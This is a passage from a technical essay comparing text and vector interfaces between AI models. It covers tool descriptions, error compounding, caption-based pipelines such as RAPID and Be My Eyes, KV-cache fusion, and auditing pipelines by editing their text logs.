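Poor tool descriptions are still common. Many developers now offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs called servers to describe their tools to language models. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them, wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449, and no description of what a tool returns in 3,093. When several servers did the same job, models chose the one with a good description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

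Tools with similar names are also easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, and lists wrong tools and incorrect parameters as the most common failures. A schema may also leave it unclear whether a date should be "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Visual ChatGPT could manage without such examples, perhaps because its tools took at most three inputs.

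*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these mistakes matter in longer tasks by giving 20 models 1,000 tasks involving 220 real tools. The requests never named a tool, and each task came with some tools it didn't need. The models passed between 40.2% and 82.2% of the tasks. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, reports a top score of 83.6% under revised scoring.

An automated diagnosis attributed 36.7% of the failures to tool use, including 9.0% to choosing the wrong tool and 6.9% to badly formed calls. Most of the remaining tool failures came from not using a tool at all or not recovering from an error. The other 63.3% of failures were mistakes such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the results wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% of the tasks. By this diagnosis, the main cause of failure was choosing the wrong tool in only about 0.4%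 of all its tasks, and badly formed calls in about 2.5%. Much of the trouble with tool choice in 2023 therefore came from the models of the time, although any system that picks tools by description still needs good descriptions.

### Fitting the tools into the prompt

MM-ReAct's controller could take in 4,096 tokens at once, including the instructions, the description of every expert, the sample dialogues, the conversation and the experts' results. If each expert needed 150 tokens of description and examples, twenty experts would take 3,000 tokens and leave 1,096 for everything else. Yang and colleagues didn't report how full the prompt was, but they said its size limited the number of experts.

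Visual ChatGPT kept at most 2,000 tokens of conversation history and cut the rest. In a long conversation, this could remove the name of a picture that the user later wanted to edit. Shen and colleagues noted that some models could accept 32,000 tokens, but considered even that too little to connect large numbers of models.

Prompts have since become much longer, but so have the lists of tools. In one example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens, more than 13 times MM-ReAct's entire limit. Claude also becomes less accurate at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide that covers its current models.

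Anthropic's solution is to leave most tool descriptions out of the prompt and let the model search for them. By default, a search returns up to five matching tools from a collection of up to 10,000. On an internal test with a large tool library, this raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. HuggingGPT had used a simpler version of the idea, showing ChatGPT only the most downloaded models for each type of task. Long tool lists still need some kind of filter, even though the 4,096-token limit of 2023 is no longer a problem.

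### How errors build up

If a request needs n steps and a failure at any step ruins the result, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the chance that step i succeeds when all the earlier ones have. Six steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, so about one request in four fails. To succeed 95% of the time overall, each of the six steps would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

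Retrying a failed step helps only if the program detects the failure. If it detects every failure and retries each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, all six steps succeed 98.5% of the time. If it detects only half of the failures, they all succeed 85% of the time. A missing file causes an error message that the program can detect, but a captioner that mistakes a dog for a cat returns a normal-looking sentence.

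Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured the build-up directly in a small study. At each step, a model had to choose between tools according to whether the last number was odd or even, then pass that number on. The researchers supplied a correct history before every step in one condition and let the model continue from its own earlier results in the other. In chains of six steps, Llama-3.1-8B made the right call 57% of the time with a correct history and 18% with its own.

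The scoring overstates the effect of an early mistake, because after one, the model could no longer reach the expected numbers and every later step counted as wrong. When Noorain and colleagues instead judged whether each call was right for the number the model had, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for another small model. Most of the loss therefore came from passing on a wrong value, which a pipeline does whenever it treats a false caption as fact.

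Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, made no mistakes in 298 steps of the same kind of task. Errors still compound in any chain of steps, but better models make fewer of them. The same applies to an end-to-end model that calls tools in sequence, though it needs fewer steps if it can answer a question about a picture directly.

### What HuggingGPT's evaluators found

Shen and colleagues asked three experts to judge HuggingGPT on 130 requests, each combining three to five types of task. The experts judged what percentage of the plans and model choices could run (the "passing rate") and what percentage suited the request ("rationality"). They also judged whether the final result satisfied the user.

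| Controller | Plans: could run | Plans: rational | Model choices: could run | Model choices: rational | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.22% | 78.47% | 93.89% | 84.29% | 63.08% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.41% | 58.41% | not reported | not reported | 15.64% |
| Alpaca-13B | 51.04% | 32.17% | not reported | not reported | 6.92% |

The paper's appendix doesn't specify whether the experts judged GPT-3.5's model choices for every request or only for those with a rational plan. If they judged only those with a rational plan, both stages were rational in about 66% of requests (0.7847 × 0.8429, the product of the two rationality scores), which is close to the 63% of requests resolved. If they judged every request, that share could be anywhere from 62.8% to 78.5%, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

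Since 78.47% of plans were rational but only 63.08% of requests were resolved, at least 15% of requests failed despite a rational plan. The cause could have been the choice of model, an expert model's mistake or an error in the final answer. At least 12% of plans could run but didn't suit the request. These are harder to fix than plans that fail to run, because they produce no error message.

On the 46 requests that expert annotators had labelled, GPT-3.5's plans matched the annotators' in only 18.18% of sequential cases and 20.83% of branching ones, while GPT-4's matched in 41.36% and 58.33%. GPT-3.5's scores are much lower than the 78.47% in the table, partly because a plan can be reasonable without matching the annotator's. There were so few requests of each kind that one more match would raise a score by more than four points.

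### Why a wrong answer can't correct the captioner

If a pipeline kept missing colours, its developer could rewrite a prompt, train the captioner on better captions or replace it. But the developer couldn't train the whole pipeline together on correct answers, because ordinary gradient-based training can't pass corrections back through the text that one model sends to the next.

Training works by small adjustments. For each weight θ, it calculates how the error L would change if θ changed very slightly, and then moves θ in the direction that reduces the error. Across a vector interface, the calculation is

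∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂v × ∂v/∂θ,

where v is the vector that an encoder passes to the language model. (With many numbers in v, the effects add up.) The first factor gives the effect of the vector on the error, and the second gives the effect of the encoder's weight on the vector. Together they show how to change the encoder. The language model can stay fixed while this happens, as it did in Frozen.

Suppose a captioner has written "A man" and gives the next word "riding" a probability of 0.60 and "wearing" 0.10. It picks the more likely word. A tiny change in a weight might move these probabilities to 0.599 and 0.101, but the captioner still writes "riding". The language model receives the same caption and gives the same wrong answer about the jacket, so the error doesn't change and the calculated correction is zero. A bigger change could eventually produce "wearing a red jacket", but the calculation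 doesn't show which way to change the weights to get there. Picking words at random according to their probabilities doesn't solve this, because the next model still receives one definite word.

No part of the pipeline learns to produce what the next one needs. More capable language models don't remove this obstacle, so it is a problem with the design. Reinforcement learning can get around it by rewarding whole outputs that lead to good results.

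### What it costs to replace a part

Because the components communicated through text, a new language model was easy to connect. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave MM-ReAct a GPT-4 controller without any training. But a new controller didn't always work well with the old prompts and experts. With Vicuna-13B, HuggingGPT resolved about a quarter as many requests as it did with GPT-3.5.

Changing the tools can cause problems too. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) merged tools into combined ones, but the small model Qwen3-4B often kept using the original names, and the program rejected 66% of its calls. When the program instead carried out the original action that a rejected call named, the success rate rose by 38 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 69 points for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the models often chose the right action but used the wrong name.

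Replacing the language model in an end-to-end system usually requires more training. Each language model learns its own embeddings, often of a different length, so vectors that suit one model are of little use to another. *VPGTrans* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2023) puts the training time for one version of BLIP-2 at more than 600 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, with over 100 million image-text pairs. A developer who wanted a newer language model would have to repeat much of this training.

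Zhang and colleagues found a cheaper way to make the switch:

1. They kept the trained vision part and trained a small converter from the old language model's word embeddings to the new one's. This usually took less than ten minutes on one processor.
2. They combined the converter with the old connecting layer to get a starting point for a new one.
3. They trained the new layer alone for one pass through the data, at five times the usual learning rate.
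4. They trained the layer and the vision part together.

Switching BLIP-2 from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to one with 6.7 billion took less than 10% of the computing time and 10.7% of the data needed to train the larger version in the usual way. The result scored 2.9 points higher on VQAv2 than that version. Switching to a language model from a different family saved less, and switching between two small models of different families wasn't efficient.

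The third step matters because corrections can also make a model worse. When Zhang and colleagues connected the trained vision part to a new language model through a randomly initialized layer and trained both at once, performance on detailed visual questions fell. They suspected that the new layer had sent back misleading corrections. This can't happen to a pipeline's captioner, because a new controller can't change the captioner's weights.

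End-to-end models also need new training data for abilities that a pipeline could gain by adding an expert. Wu and colleagues asked whether every new kind of input would require a completely new model.

Most developers had less reason to build a pipeline once they could send images to a finished model through an API. The model's maker paid for the data and retraining, and spread the cost over all its customers. A team with its own pipeline still had to maintain the prompts, parsers and experts, and retest them whenever one changed.

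## Where does text between models survive, and where have vectors replaced it?

Text links survive mainly where developers combine models that they can't train together, or can't afford to. In 2025 several research groups returned to having one model caption an image and another reason from the caption, because some of the best open reasoning models accepted only text. A few of these systems outscored GPT-4o on questions about pictures. Among commercial products, speech cascades are the clearest example of text links still in use. Vectors have replaced text in most links between parts that one developer trains as a unit, and researchers have begun to try them between separate language models.

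### Rewarding a caption for the answer it leads to

The language model inside an open multimodal model is often older than the best text-only ones, because replacing it requires training a new connection to the image encoder. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing connection and adds a second language model. In this system, called RAPID, a vision model receives the image and the question, then writes a caption suited to the question and a tentative solution. A text-only reasoner receives the question and both texts. Its prompt includes a warning that the tentative solution may be wrong and an instruction to keep that answer unless there is enough evidence against it.

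PICa's captioner never learned from GPT-3's wrong answers. RAPID's captioner does learn from its reasoner's answers, through reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished caption. The vision model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and each round of caption training has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL writes four captions for the same image and question.
2. A frozen reasoner, R1-Distilled-7B, answers the question from each caption, without the tentative solution.
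3. A caption earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program deducts 0.1 when a text leads to the right answer without describing the image, which discourages Qwen2.5-VL from simply solving the problem.
4. The program compares each reward Rᵢ with the others and adjusts Qwen2.5-VL's weights to make the better captions more probable and the worse ones less so.

The comparison in the last step produces a number called the advantage:

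Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the question is about the colour of the snowboarder's jacket, and only one of the four captions mentions that it is red. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so that caption has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The captioner becomes more likely to mention colour, although nobody has labelled it as the missing detail. If all four captions lead to the right answer, or none do, the advantages are zero and that question provides no training signal.

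One example of the effect is a question about how much fuel a certain car would use in a year of motorway driving. The picture was a bar chart of miles per gallon, with a table of speeds and prices below it. Without the caption training, the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL copied out the speeds and prices but none of the fuel figures. After the training, it listed all the fuel figures, including 33 miles per gallon for this car. The driver covered 4,250 miles a month, so the car would need 4,250 × 12 / 33 ≈ 1,545 gallons, and the nearest answer option was 1,500.

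Before this training, general captions worked better than captions written for the question. Afterwards, question-specific captions worked better, with a final average of 53.2% against 51.1%. A captioner apparently has to learn how to use a question, which fits the CaptionQA result that a list of topics made captions worse.

Replacing R1-Distilled-7B with Qwen3-8B, a stronger reasoner, during training lowered the average score to 51.3%. Gou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B could succeed with brief captions, so training rewarded some that left details out. Captions averaged 153 tokens after training with Qwen3-8B, compared with 654 with R1-Distilled-7B. Rewarding longer captions raised the average length to about 627 tokens but didn't close the gap in scores.

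### How much of the gain came from the reasoner?

Gou and colleagues tested RAPID on seven image-based benchmarks of mathematical, scientific and logical reasoning, including MathVista and MMMU. The table gives average accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Vision model | On its own | With RAPID | Text-only reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6% | 49.2% | Qwen3-8B |
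| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 53.2% | Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.2% | 55.9% | Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.2% | 57.4% | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.8% | 58.0% | GPT-OSS-120B |

On the same benchmarks, GPT-4o averaged 47.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53.9%. Connecting the 7B model to Qwen3-8B, before any new training, raised its average to 47.5% and accounted for about half of its 11.2-point gain. Training the tentative solutions added 3.0 points, and training the captions added 2.7.

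The 5.5-point gain from the connection came from questions that need a lot of reasoning. On MathVision, which uses problems from mathematics competitions, the score rose from 25.8% to 40.4%. On MathVista it fell from 70.3% to 70.0%. When Gou and colleagues connected three other vision models to Qwen3-8B, the scores rose by 13 or 14 points on MathVision and fell by between 0.8 and 2.3 on MathVista.

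A control experiment used one model in both roles to test whether the two-step method helps by itself. The trained 7B model wrote its caption and tentative solution, then answered the question with those texts in its prompt. It averaged 46.1%, compared with 44.7% when it answered directly. With Qwen3-8B as the reasoner, the average was 53.2%, so the better reasoner added about seven points and the extra writing step about one.

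Even that one point is doubtful, because the caption training had slightly weakened the model's own problem-solving. A version without that training scored 45.9% when answering directly, almost the same as the two-step method. The model also still had the image during the second step, so the test measures the benefit of writing a description first, not how much RAPID loses by withholding the image from its reasoner.

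Two end-to-end models built on Qwen3-8B give a rough idea of that loss. Keye-VL-8B averaged 58.6% and InternVL3.5-8B 60.3%, between five and seven points more than RAPID with the same language model. They also differ from RAPID in their image encoders and training data, so the vector link may not account for the whole difference.

Those points took far more computation to gain. Gou and colleagues estimate that Keye-VL used 1,250 times as much training computation as the 7B version of RAPID, and InternVL3.5 used 864 times as much. RAPID's training cost about $250 in rented processors. But the estimate counts only the new training and leaves out what Alibaba spent on Qwen2.5-VL. RAPID is cheap for someone who can start with a finished end-to-end model. Its text interface is built on top of a vector interface instead of replacing it.

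### The same language model with and without the picture

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the text interface more directly. A small vision model, the perceiver, receives the image and the question. A much larger reasoner, which receives only text, can query the perceiver for details over up to five turns. The perceiver then gives the final answer based on their conversation.

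One of the reasoners was GPT-4o, restricted to text. GPT-4o can also take images as input, so its scores show how the same language model does with direct access to the images. The perceiver was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column gives the share of the image's benefit that was retained in text, the same measure used to compare the 2023 benchmarks.

| Test | Perceiver alone | GPT-4o without the image | GPT-4o with the perceiver | GPT-4o with the image | Share recovered |
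|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 54.6 | 48.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 81% |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.6 | 29.4 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 75% |
| MathVista | 67.7 | 30.9 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 108% |
| MathVision | 26.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 53% |

In the 2023 tests the share ranged from 23% to 65%, so text had become a better substitute. The perceiver was stronger than the 2023 captioners, was given the question, and had been trained for the role. The MathVista figure is misleading, though, because the perceiver alone scored 67.7%, already above GPT-4o, so the conversation with a larger model added almost nothing.

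On the other tests, the division of labour did help. One question was about the family of a plant in a botanical drawing. Working alone, the perceiver identified long, narrow leaves and chose the grasses. In conversation with GPT-4o, it described the leaves and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. GPT-4o correctly inferred from this that the plant was a sedge, using botanical knowledge that the small perceiver lacked.

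Huang and colleagues generated the training data by having GPT-4o play both roles and keeping the conversations that reached the right answer. They discarded a question if all eight attempts failed, which typically happened when the visual information was too complex or abstract to put into words. The perceiver was therefore trained on images that text can describe.

Letting the reasoner ask the perceiver follow-up questions mattered less than MM-ReAct's design might suggest. When Huang and colleagues limited the perceiver to one reply, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The perceiver had the question from the start, so its first description could already cover most of what the reasoner needed.

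The main result used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no vision. With InternVL3-8B as its perceiver, it beat GPT-4o on all four tests, scoring 69.7% on MMMU and 50.6% on MathVision. But much of its lead was in mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6% on MathVision even without the pictures, more than GPT-4o scored with them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal comparison would be a version of DeepSeek-R1 with fully trained vision, which they could not build.

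### When direct answers beat a larger reasoner

A separate reasoner doesn't always make up for the loss of the image. In *MetaCaptioner*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model to write detailed captions. In one test, it described each picture or video for a text-only reasoner, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the other, it answered the questions itself.

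| Test | Captions for the 32B reasoner | The 8B model answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| MathVista | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| MathVision | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| InfographicVQA (text-heavy graphics) | 57.0 | 76.6 |
| Video-MME (videos) | 26.7 | 64.2 |

MetaCaptioner did better on every test when it answered directly than when a larger language model answered from its captions, even on competition mathematics, where RAPID had gained a lot. This is probably because MetaCaptioner already reasons well. Its language component is Qwen3-8B, the same model RAPID used as its reasoner, so a larger model had less to add. Its captions also didn't include a tentative solution. Together with RAPID's results, this suggests that passing text between models helps when the outside reasoner is much better than the one already connected to the image encoder, and when the question depends more on reasoning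 than on perceiving the image.

The limits of captions are clearest in video. Answering Video-MME's four-option questions from captions gave 26.7% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Better captions of the same kind, written by GPT-4.1, didn't help, giving only 26.8% in a related test. One description of a whole video has to leave out most of what happens in it. Socratic Models at least kept a timestamped log and searched for relevant frames. A system that goes back to the video when a question arrives should lose less than one that keeps only a summary.

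The advantage of a separate reasoner may also be temporary. Pairing DeepSeek-R1 with a perceiver made sense because R1 was a strong model that could not take in images. By 2026, many of the largest models with published designs could take in images themselves.

### Text that does its work during training

Captions also serve as training data, where the information they lose matters less. MetaCaptioner learned to write captions from the output of CapFlow, a text pipeline with 30 specialised agents. CapFlow first sorts a picture by type, then assigns the agents that suit it. For a document, one agent transcribes the words, others describe the layout and interpret the content, and a language model merges their reports into one caption. In tests with a text-only reasoner, CapFlow's captions were nearly as useful as GPT-4.1's on several benchmarks, at about a tenth of the cost.

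Lei and colleagues trained an end-to-end model largely as InternVL3.5-8B-Instruct had been trained, but added 4.1 million of these captions to the data. Their model averaged 71.1% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for InternVL3.5-8B-Instruct. Text-only GPT-4 had been used in a similar way to produce training data for LLaVA. A pipeline that is too slow or loses too much information to answer users can still be useful for producing training data for a model with a vector interface.

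Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, used captions to check a model's reading of an image. They first measured how accurately a text-only reasoner answered questions using captions from Qwen2.5-VL models of different sizes. Accuracy rose from 66.1% with the 3B captioner to 75.1% with the 32B, but only to 75.3% with the 72B. Good captions were evidently enough for many of the questions, although a larger captioner that is given the question may also work out part of the answer.

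Tu and colleagues nevertheless advised against replacing images with captions during training, because a model that reads only text can't improve its image encoder. They compared two sets of predictions from the same model instead:

D = KL(π(answer | image, question) ‖ π(answer | caption, question)).

Here π gives the model's probabilities for each token of an answer, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If an answer is probable given the image but improbable given an accurate caption, the model may have misread the image. Training reduces D and gives more weight to successful answers with a small D. The finished model receives only the image and the question. It scored 6.0 points higher than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematical tests and 2.4 points higher on general ones, though part of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers.

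*LLMs can see and hear without any training* (Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2025), by Meta researchers and academic colleagues, returns to a training-free method close to the original Socratic one. A language model proposes captions, a scoring model rates how well each fits the picture, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. According to the article *Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal*, Llama 3.1 8B starts with 30,000 to 50,000 captions, and the 50 best go back into its prompt until the top captions stop changing much.

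In Socratic Models, choosing one caption out of 20 conveyed at most 4.3 bits about the image. Choosing one out of 30,000, as in MILS, can convey about 14.9 bits (log₂ 30,000), and each further round can add more. MILS can also describe video and sound if the developer changes the scoring model. On MSR-VTT videos, it had a METEOR score of 14.4, compared with 11.3 for a model trained to caption videos. METEOR compares a caption's words and their order with human captions and accepts synonyms. Writing tens of thousands of candidates for one caption is impractical in a live assistant, but it could suit producing training data, which the MILS article also suggests.

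### Where developers chose a vector

Some researchers have replaced text with vectors to make training easier. An earlier system, De-Diffusion, turned a picture into words from which an image generator could rebuild it. To train the part that chose the words, its developers needed Gumbel-softmax, which treats the choice of a word as a weighted mixture so that corrections can pass through it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Vision Auto-Encoder*, considered this inefficient and found that it lost fine detail, so they passed 77 vectors to the image generator instead. Errors in the rebuilt picture could then pass back through the frozen generator to the image encoder, which learned from 40 million pictures without captions.

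The 77 vectors replaced text as the link between the system's parts, but people can't read them, so Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to turn them into captions. A separate image generator rebuilt pictures from these captions almost as well as from GPT-4o's. The difference between the original and rebuilt pictures was 6.64 with these captions and 6.20 with GPT-4o's (lower is better).

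Robot developers have used both text and vectors to link models. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, a planning model divides a task into steps and passes each one as an instruction in ordinary language to a second model, which controls the movements. PaLM-E and the Socratic robot had a similar division. The robot maker Figure used a vector for Helix, announced in February 2025. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the spoken or written command seven to nine times a second and condenses the result into a single vector. A much smaller network uses the latest vector and its own camera input to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two parts together, so errors in the movements could change what the larger model put into the vector.

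Figure built the larger part of Helix on an existing open-weight model, but it could still train both parts, as Google DeepMind could with its own models. The choice between text and vectors therefore probably depended more on the kind of information passed between the models than on whether they could be trained. An instruction to put a can in the recycling bin fits in a sentence and stays valid for several seconds. A description of how to adjust a grip as the can starts to slip would be long, imprecise and out of date by the time a model had written it.

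### Language models that exchange vectors

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cache-to-Cache* that text is a poor link between two language models, even though both already read and write it. A model has to compress its internal state into words, the words may be ambiguous, and writing them one token at a time is slow.

Their alternative uses the KV cache. When a language model reads a text, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer, and it consults them each time it produces a new token. In Cache-to-Cache, two models read the same question. A trained network called a fuser then converts the cache of one model, the sharer, and adds it to the cache of the other, the receiver:

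new cache at layer n = Rₙ + Fₙ(Rₙ, Sₙ),

where Rₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₙ is the sharer's cache at the matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser. A gate at each layer decides whether to add anything. Both language models stay frozen while the fuser learns from 500,000 examples to help the receiver produce the right response. Frozen's image encoder had learned in much the same way in 2021, with a picture in place of a second language model.

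Fu and colleagues compared this with a text link, in which the sharer writes an analysis of the question and the receiver reads it. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, and the scores are averages over four multiple-choice tests.

| Sharer | Receiver alone | Text link | Cache link | Speed of the cache link relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 3.5 times as fast |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 1.5 times as fast |
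| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.0 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 14.4 times as fast |

Most of the time saved came from not having to generate text. In one test, the sharer took 1,312 milliseconds to write an average of 80 tokens, while the fuser took 90 milliseconds to combine the caches. The very large speed-up with Qwen3-4B-Base is less typical, because that model often ignored instructions and wrote far too much.

The accuracy comparison gives the cache link an advantage, because it had extra training and the text link had none. The fuser has 478 million parameters, compared with the receiver's 596 million. In a control experiment, Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both sharer and receiver, so no other model contributed any knowledge. The average accuracy was still 46.4%, which is 3.8 points above the text link with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer for the cache link added only another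 1.5 points. Most of the lead over text therefore seems to come from training the link, and a text link with training like RAPID's might have narrowed it.

The method has other limits. A fuser works for one pair of models, and Fu and colleagues say that connecting many models with a reasonable amount of training is an open problem. The benefit was smaller for larger receivers, which already had more of the sharer's knowledge. A weak or mistaken sharer could also mislead the receiver, as it could through text.

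### Will competition remove text?

These experiments support a simple argument that text between models is on its way out:

1. Vectors can carry more information than text.
2. Joint training turns that capacity into better results.
3. Developers choose the design that performs best.
4. Competition will therefore remove text from the links between models.

A vector can hold far more information than a text token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 16,384. No model uses all of that capacity, and some tasks don't need it. Little information is lost when a model writes out the words on a receipt or the next step of a robot's plan. The extra capacity matters for details such as the position of a point on a table or the colours of forty books.

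Keye-VL and InternVL3.5 outscore RAPID with the same language model, which shows that joint training does make use of the vector link. But developers can now train text links too. RAPID's captioner learned from the reasoner's final answers even though only text passed between them. This method is cruder because it gives one score to a caption of several hundred tokens, while a vector interface receives a separate correction for every number. Its practical advantage is that the captioner's training doesn't tie it to one reasoner.

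That advantage weakens the claim that developers simply choose what performs best. Besides performance on a fixed test, a developer has to consider how soon the system will be ready and what the next upgrade will cost. Gou and colleagues trained their captioner with R1-Distilled-7B, then connected it to other reasoners without further training. The average score was 51.0% with Qwen3-4B, 53.2% with Qwen3-8B and 53.6% with Qwen3-14B. The small gain from 8B to 14B suggests that the captions or the tentative solutions were beginning to limit performance. Still, a team could try a new reasoner on the day of its release, even if no version with vision existed yet.

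The perceiver can be replaced too. Huang and colleagues used Lingshu-7B, a medical vision model, and gave it the same general training in conversation as the other perceivers, with no medical examples. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoner, the pair scored 76.7% on MMMU's medical questions, compared with 65.3% for Lingshu-7B alone and 78.0% for GPT-4o.

Text also lets models from different suppliers work together. A hospital can connect one company's vision model to another's reasoner without either supplier's help. Ten models that all read and write English can exchange messages in any combination, but connecting them through fusers would take 90 fusers (10 × 9), one for each direction between each pair. A new version of any model could require replacing 18 of them. Building a fuser also requires access to both models' internal numbers, which companies generally don't provide when they sell models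 through an API.

Text also makes debugging easier. When a caption omitted the fuel figures, anyone who read it could tell that the captioner was at fault and that no reasoner could have found the answer. Finding such a fault in a fused cache would require special analysis. Companies that must keep records have a similar reason to prefer text, as they do with voice cascades. Fu and colleagues, however, list the absence of explicit text as a possible privacy benefit.

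None of this shows that text performs better, and not all its advocates claim that it does. Gou and colleagues call a powerful unified model the ultimate goal, and present RAPID as an economical stopgap and a source of training data for such models. The argument from competition is strongest for a link inside one company's product, where the same two parts will work together millions of times and even a small gain repays the cost of joint training. It is much weaker where the parts come from different suppliers or change every few months, because competition there also rewards whoever can replace a part quickly.

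| Link | What crosses it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model to reasoner in RAPID | A caption and a tentative solution | New reasoners work without retraining the captioner |
| Perceiver and reasoner in Be My Eyes | Questions and answers in text | The reasoner can't take in images |
| CapFlow to the model that learns from it | Captions, during training only | Any model can learn from text |
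| Speech recogniser to language model in a voice cascade | A transcript | Cost, control and a free choice of language model |
| Planner to controller in Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Instructions in ordinary language | Each step is easy to put into words |
| Planner to controller in Helix | One vector, several times a second | Joint training and fast, detailed control |
| Image encoder to language model in Keye-VL and InternVL3.5 | Vectors | Higher accuracy, for a developer who can pay for the training |
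| Image encoder to image generator in the Vision-Language-Vision system | 77 vectors | Corrections can pass back to the encoder |
| Sharer to receiver in Cache-to-Cache | A converted KV cache | Speed and accuracy, if both models' internal numbers are available |

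## Did the text show what the system was doing?

The text in a Socratic-style pipeline showed what one model had passed to the next, but not how either model had arrived at its output. Zeng and colleagues described language as "an interpretable window" into the behaviour of their systems, even for non-experts. The claim is strongest when text is the only link between the image and the answer, because an auditor can then change the text, run the system again and compare the answers. It is weaker when the language model relies on general knowledge instead, or when training has given the text a different purpose.

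### Readable, true and faithful

Text is legible if a person can read it, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. Legible, faithful text can still be false. When CLIP mistakenly detected a hamster on the staircase, the log was wrong about what was there, but it correctly recorded the information GPT-3 was given when it named a hamster among those the camera wearer had met.

GPT-3's explanations of its own answers were less dependable than the log. Zeng and colleagues got these explanations by adding "This is because:" after an answer. GPT-3 explained the wearer's trip to the front porch by writing that the wearer had seen a package there and "knew that I was expecting it". The log entry listed a porch, a door, a package and the activity of receiving it, but nothing about expecting one.

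Two other explanations that GPT-3 generated from the same log contradict each other. One was that the wearer had not driven that day because "I was at home all day". The other was that the wearer had chopped wood because they were camping and it was getting cold. The log included an entry at a campsite.

A reader can catch this contradiction because the log is readable. But GPT-3 used the log to produce each answer and wrote the explanation afterward, so the explanation can't have determined the answer. No part of the system used the explanation.

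### Editing the log and running it again

If text is the only link, the answer can depend on the image only through that text:

P(answer | image, text, question) = P(answer | text, question).

An auditor who knows the text and the question can't predict the language model's answer any better by also seeing the image. The equation doesn't mean that the model uses the text well, or at all. The auditor can find that out by editing the text.

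Suppose an auditor wants to check one of the demonstration's answers. Asked when the wearer last drank coffee, GPT-3 answered 10:17 AM. The log entry for that time had a place (kitchen), three objects (coffeemaker, waffle iron, kettle), an activity (making coffee) and a summary (making coffee, waffles and tea). The auditor could try three edits, each starting from the original log:

| Edit | Result to expect if GPT-3 relies on the log | What an unchanged answer would suggest |
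|---|---|---|
| Change the time to 10:45 AM | 10:45 AM | GPT-3 did not take the time from this entry |
| Change the activity to "making tea" | Perhaps still 10:17 AM | Little, because the summary still mentions coffee |
| Remove every reference to coffee from the log | No record of coffee | GPT-3 is guessing, perhaps from when people usually drink it |

As the second edit shows, one unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model failed to use a fact. The same fact may appear elsewhere in the text, so the auditor has to remove every copy.

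GPT-3's answers can also vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat each version and compare how often each answer appears. A suitable measure is the total variation distance,

D = ½ × Σₐ |P(a | original text) − P(a | edited text)|,

where the sum covers every possible answer a. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two versions never give the same answer. If GPT-3 answered 10:17 AM in 90 of 100 runs before the third edit and 15 of 100 after it, and otherwise replied that it didn't know, D would be ½ × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75.

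The auditor can run this test just by sending the model text, without access to its weights. It is much harder when components exchange vectors, because a person can't directly write the vectors that mean "tea instead of coffee".

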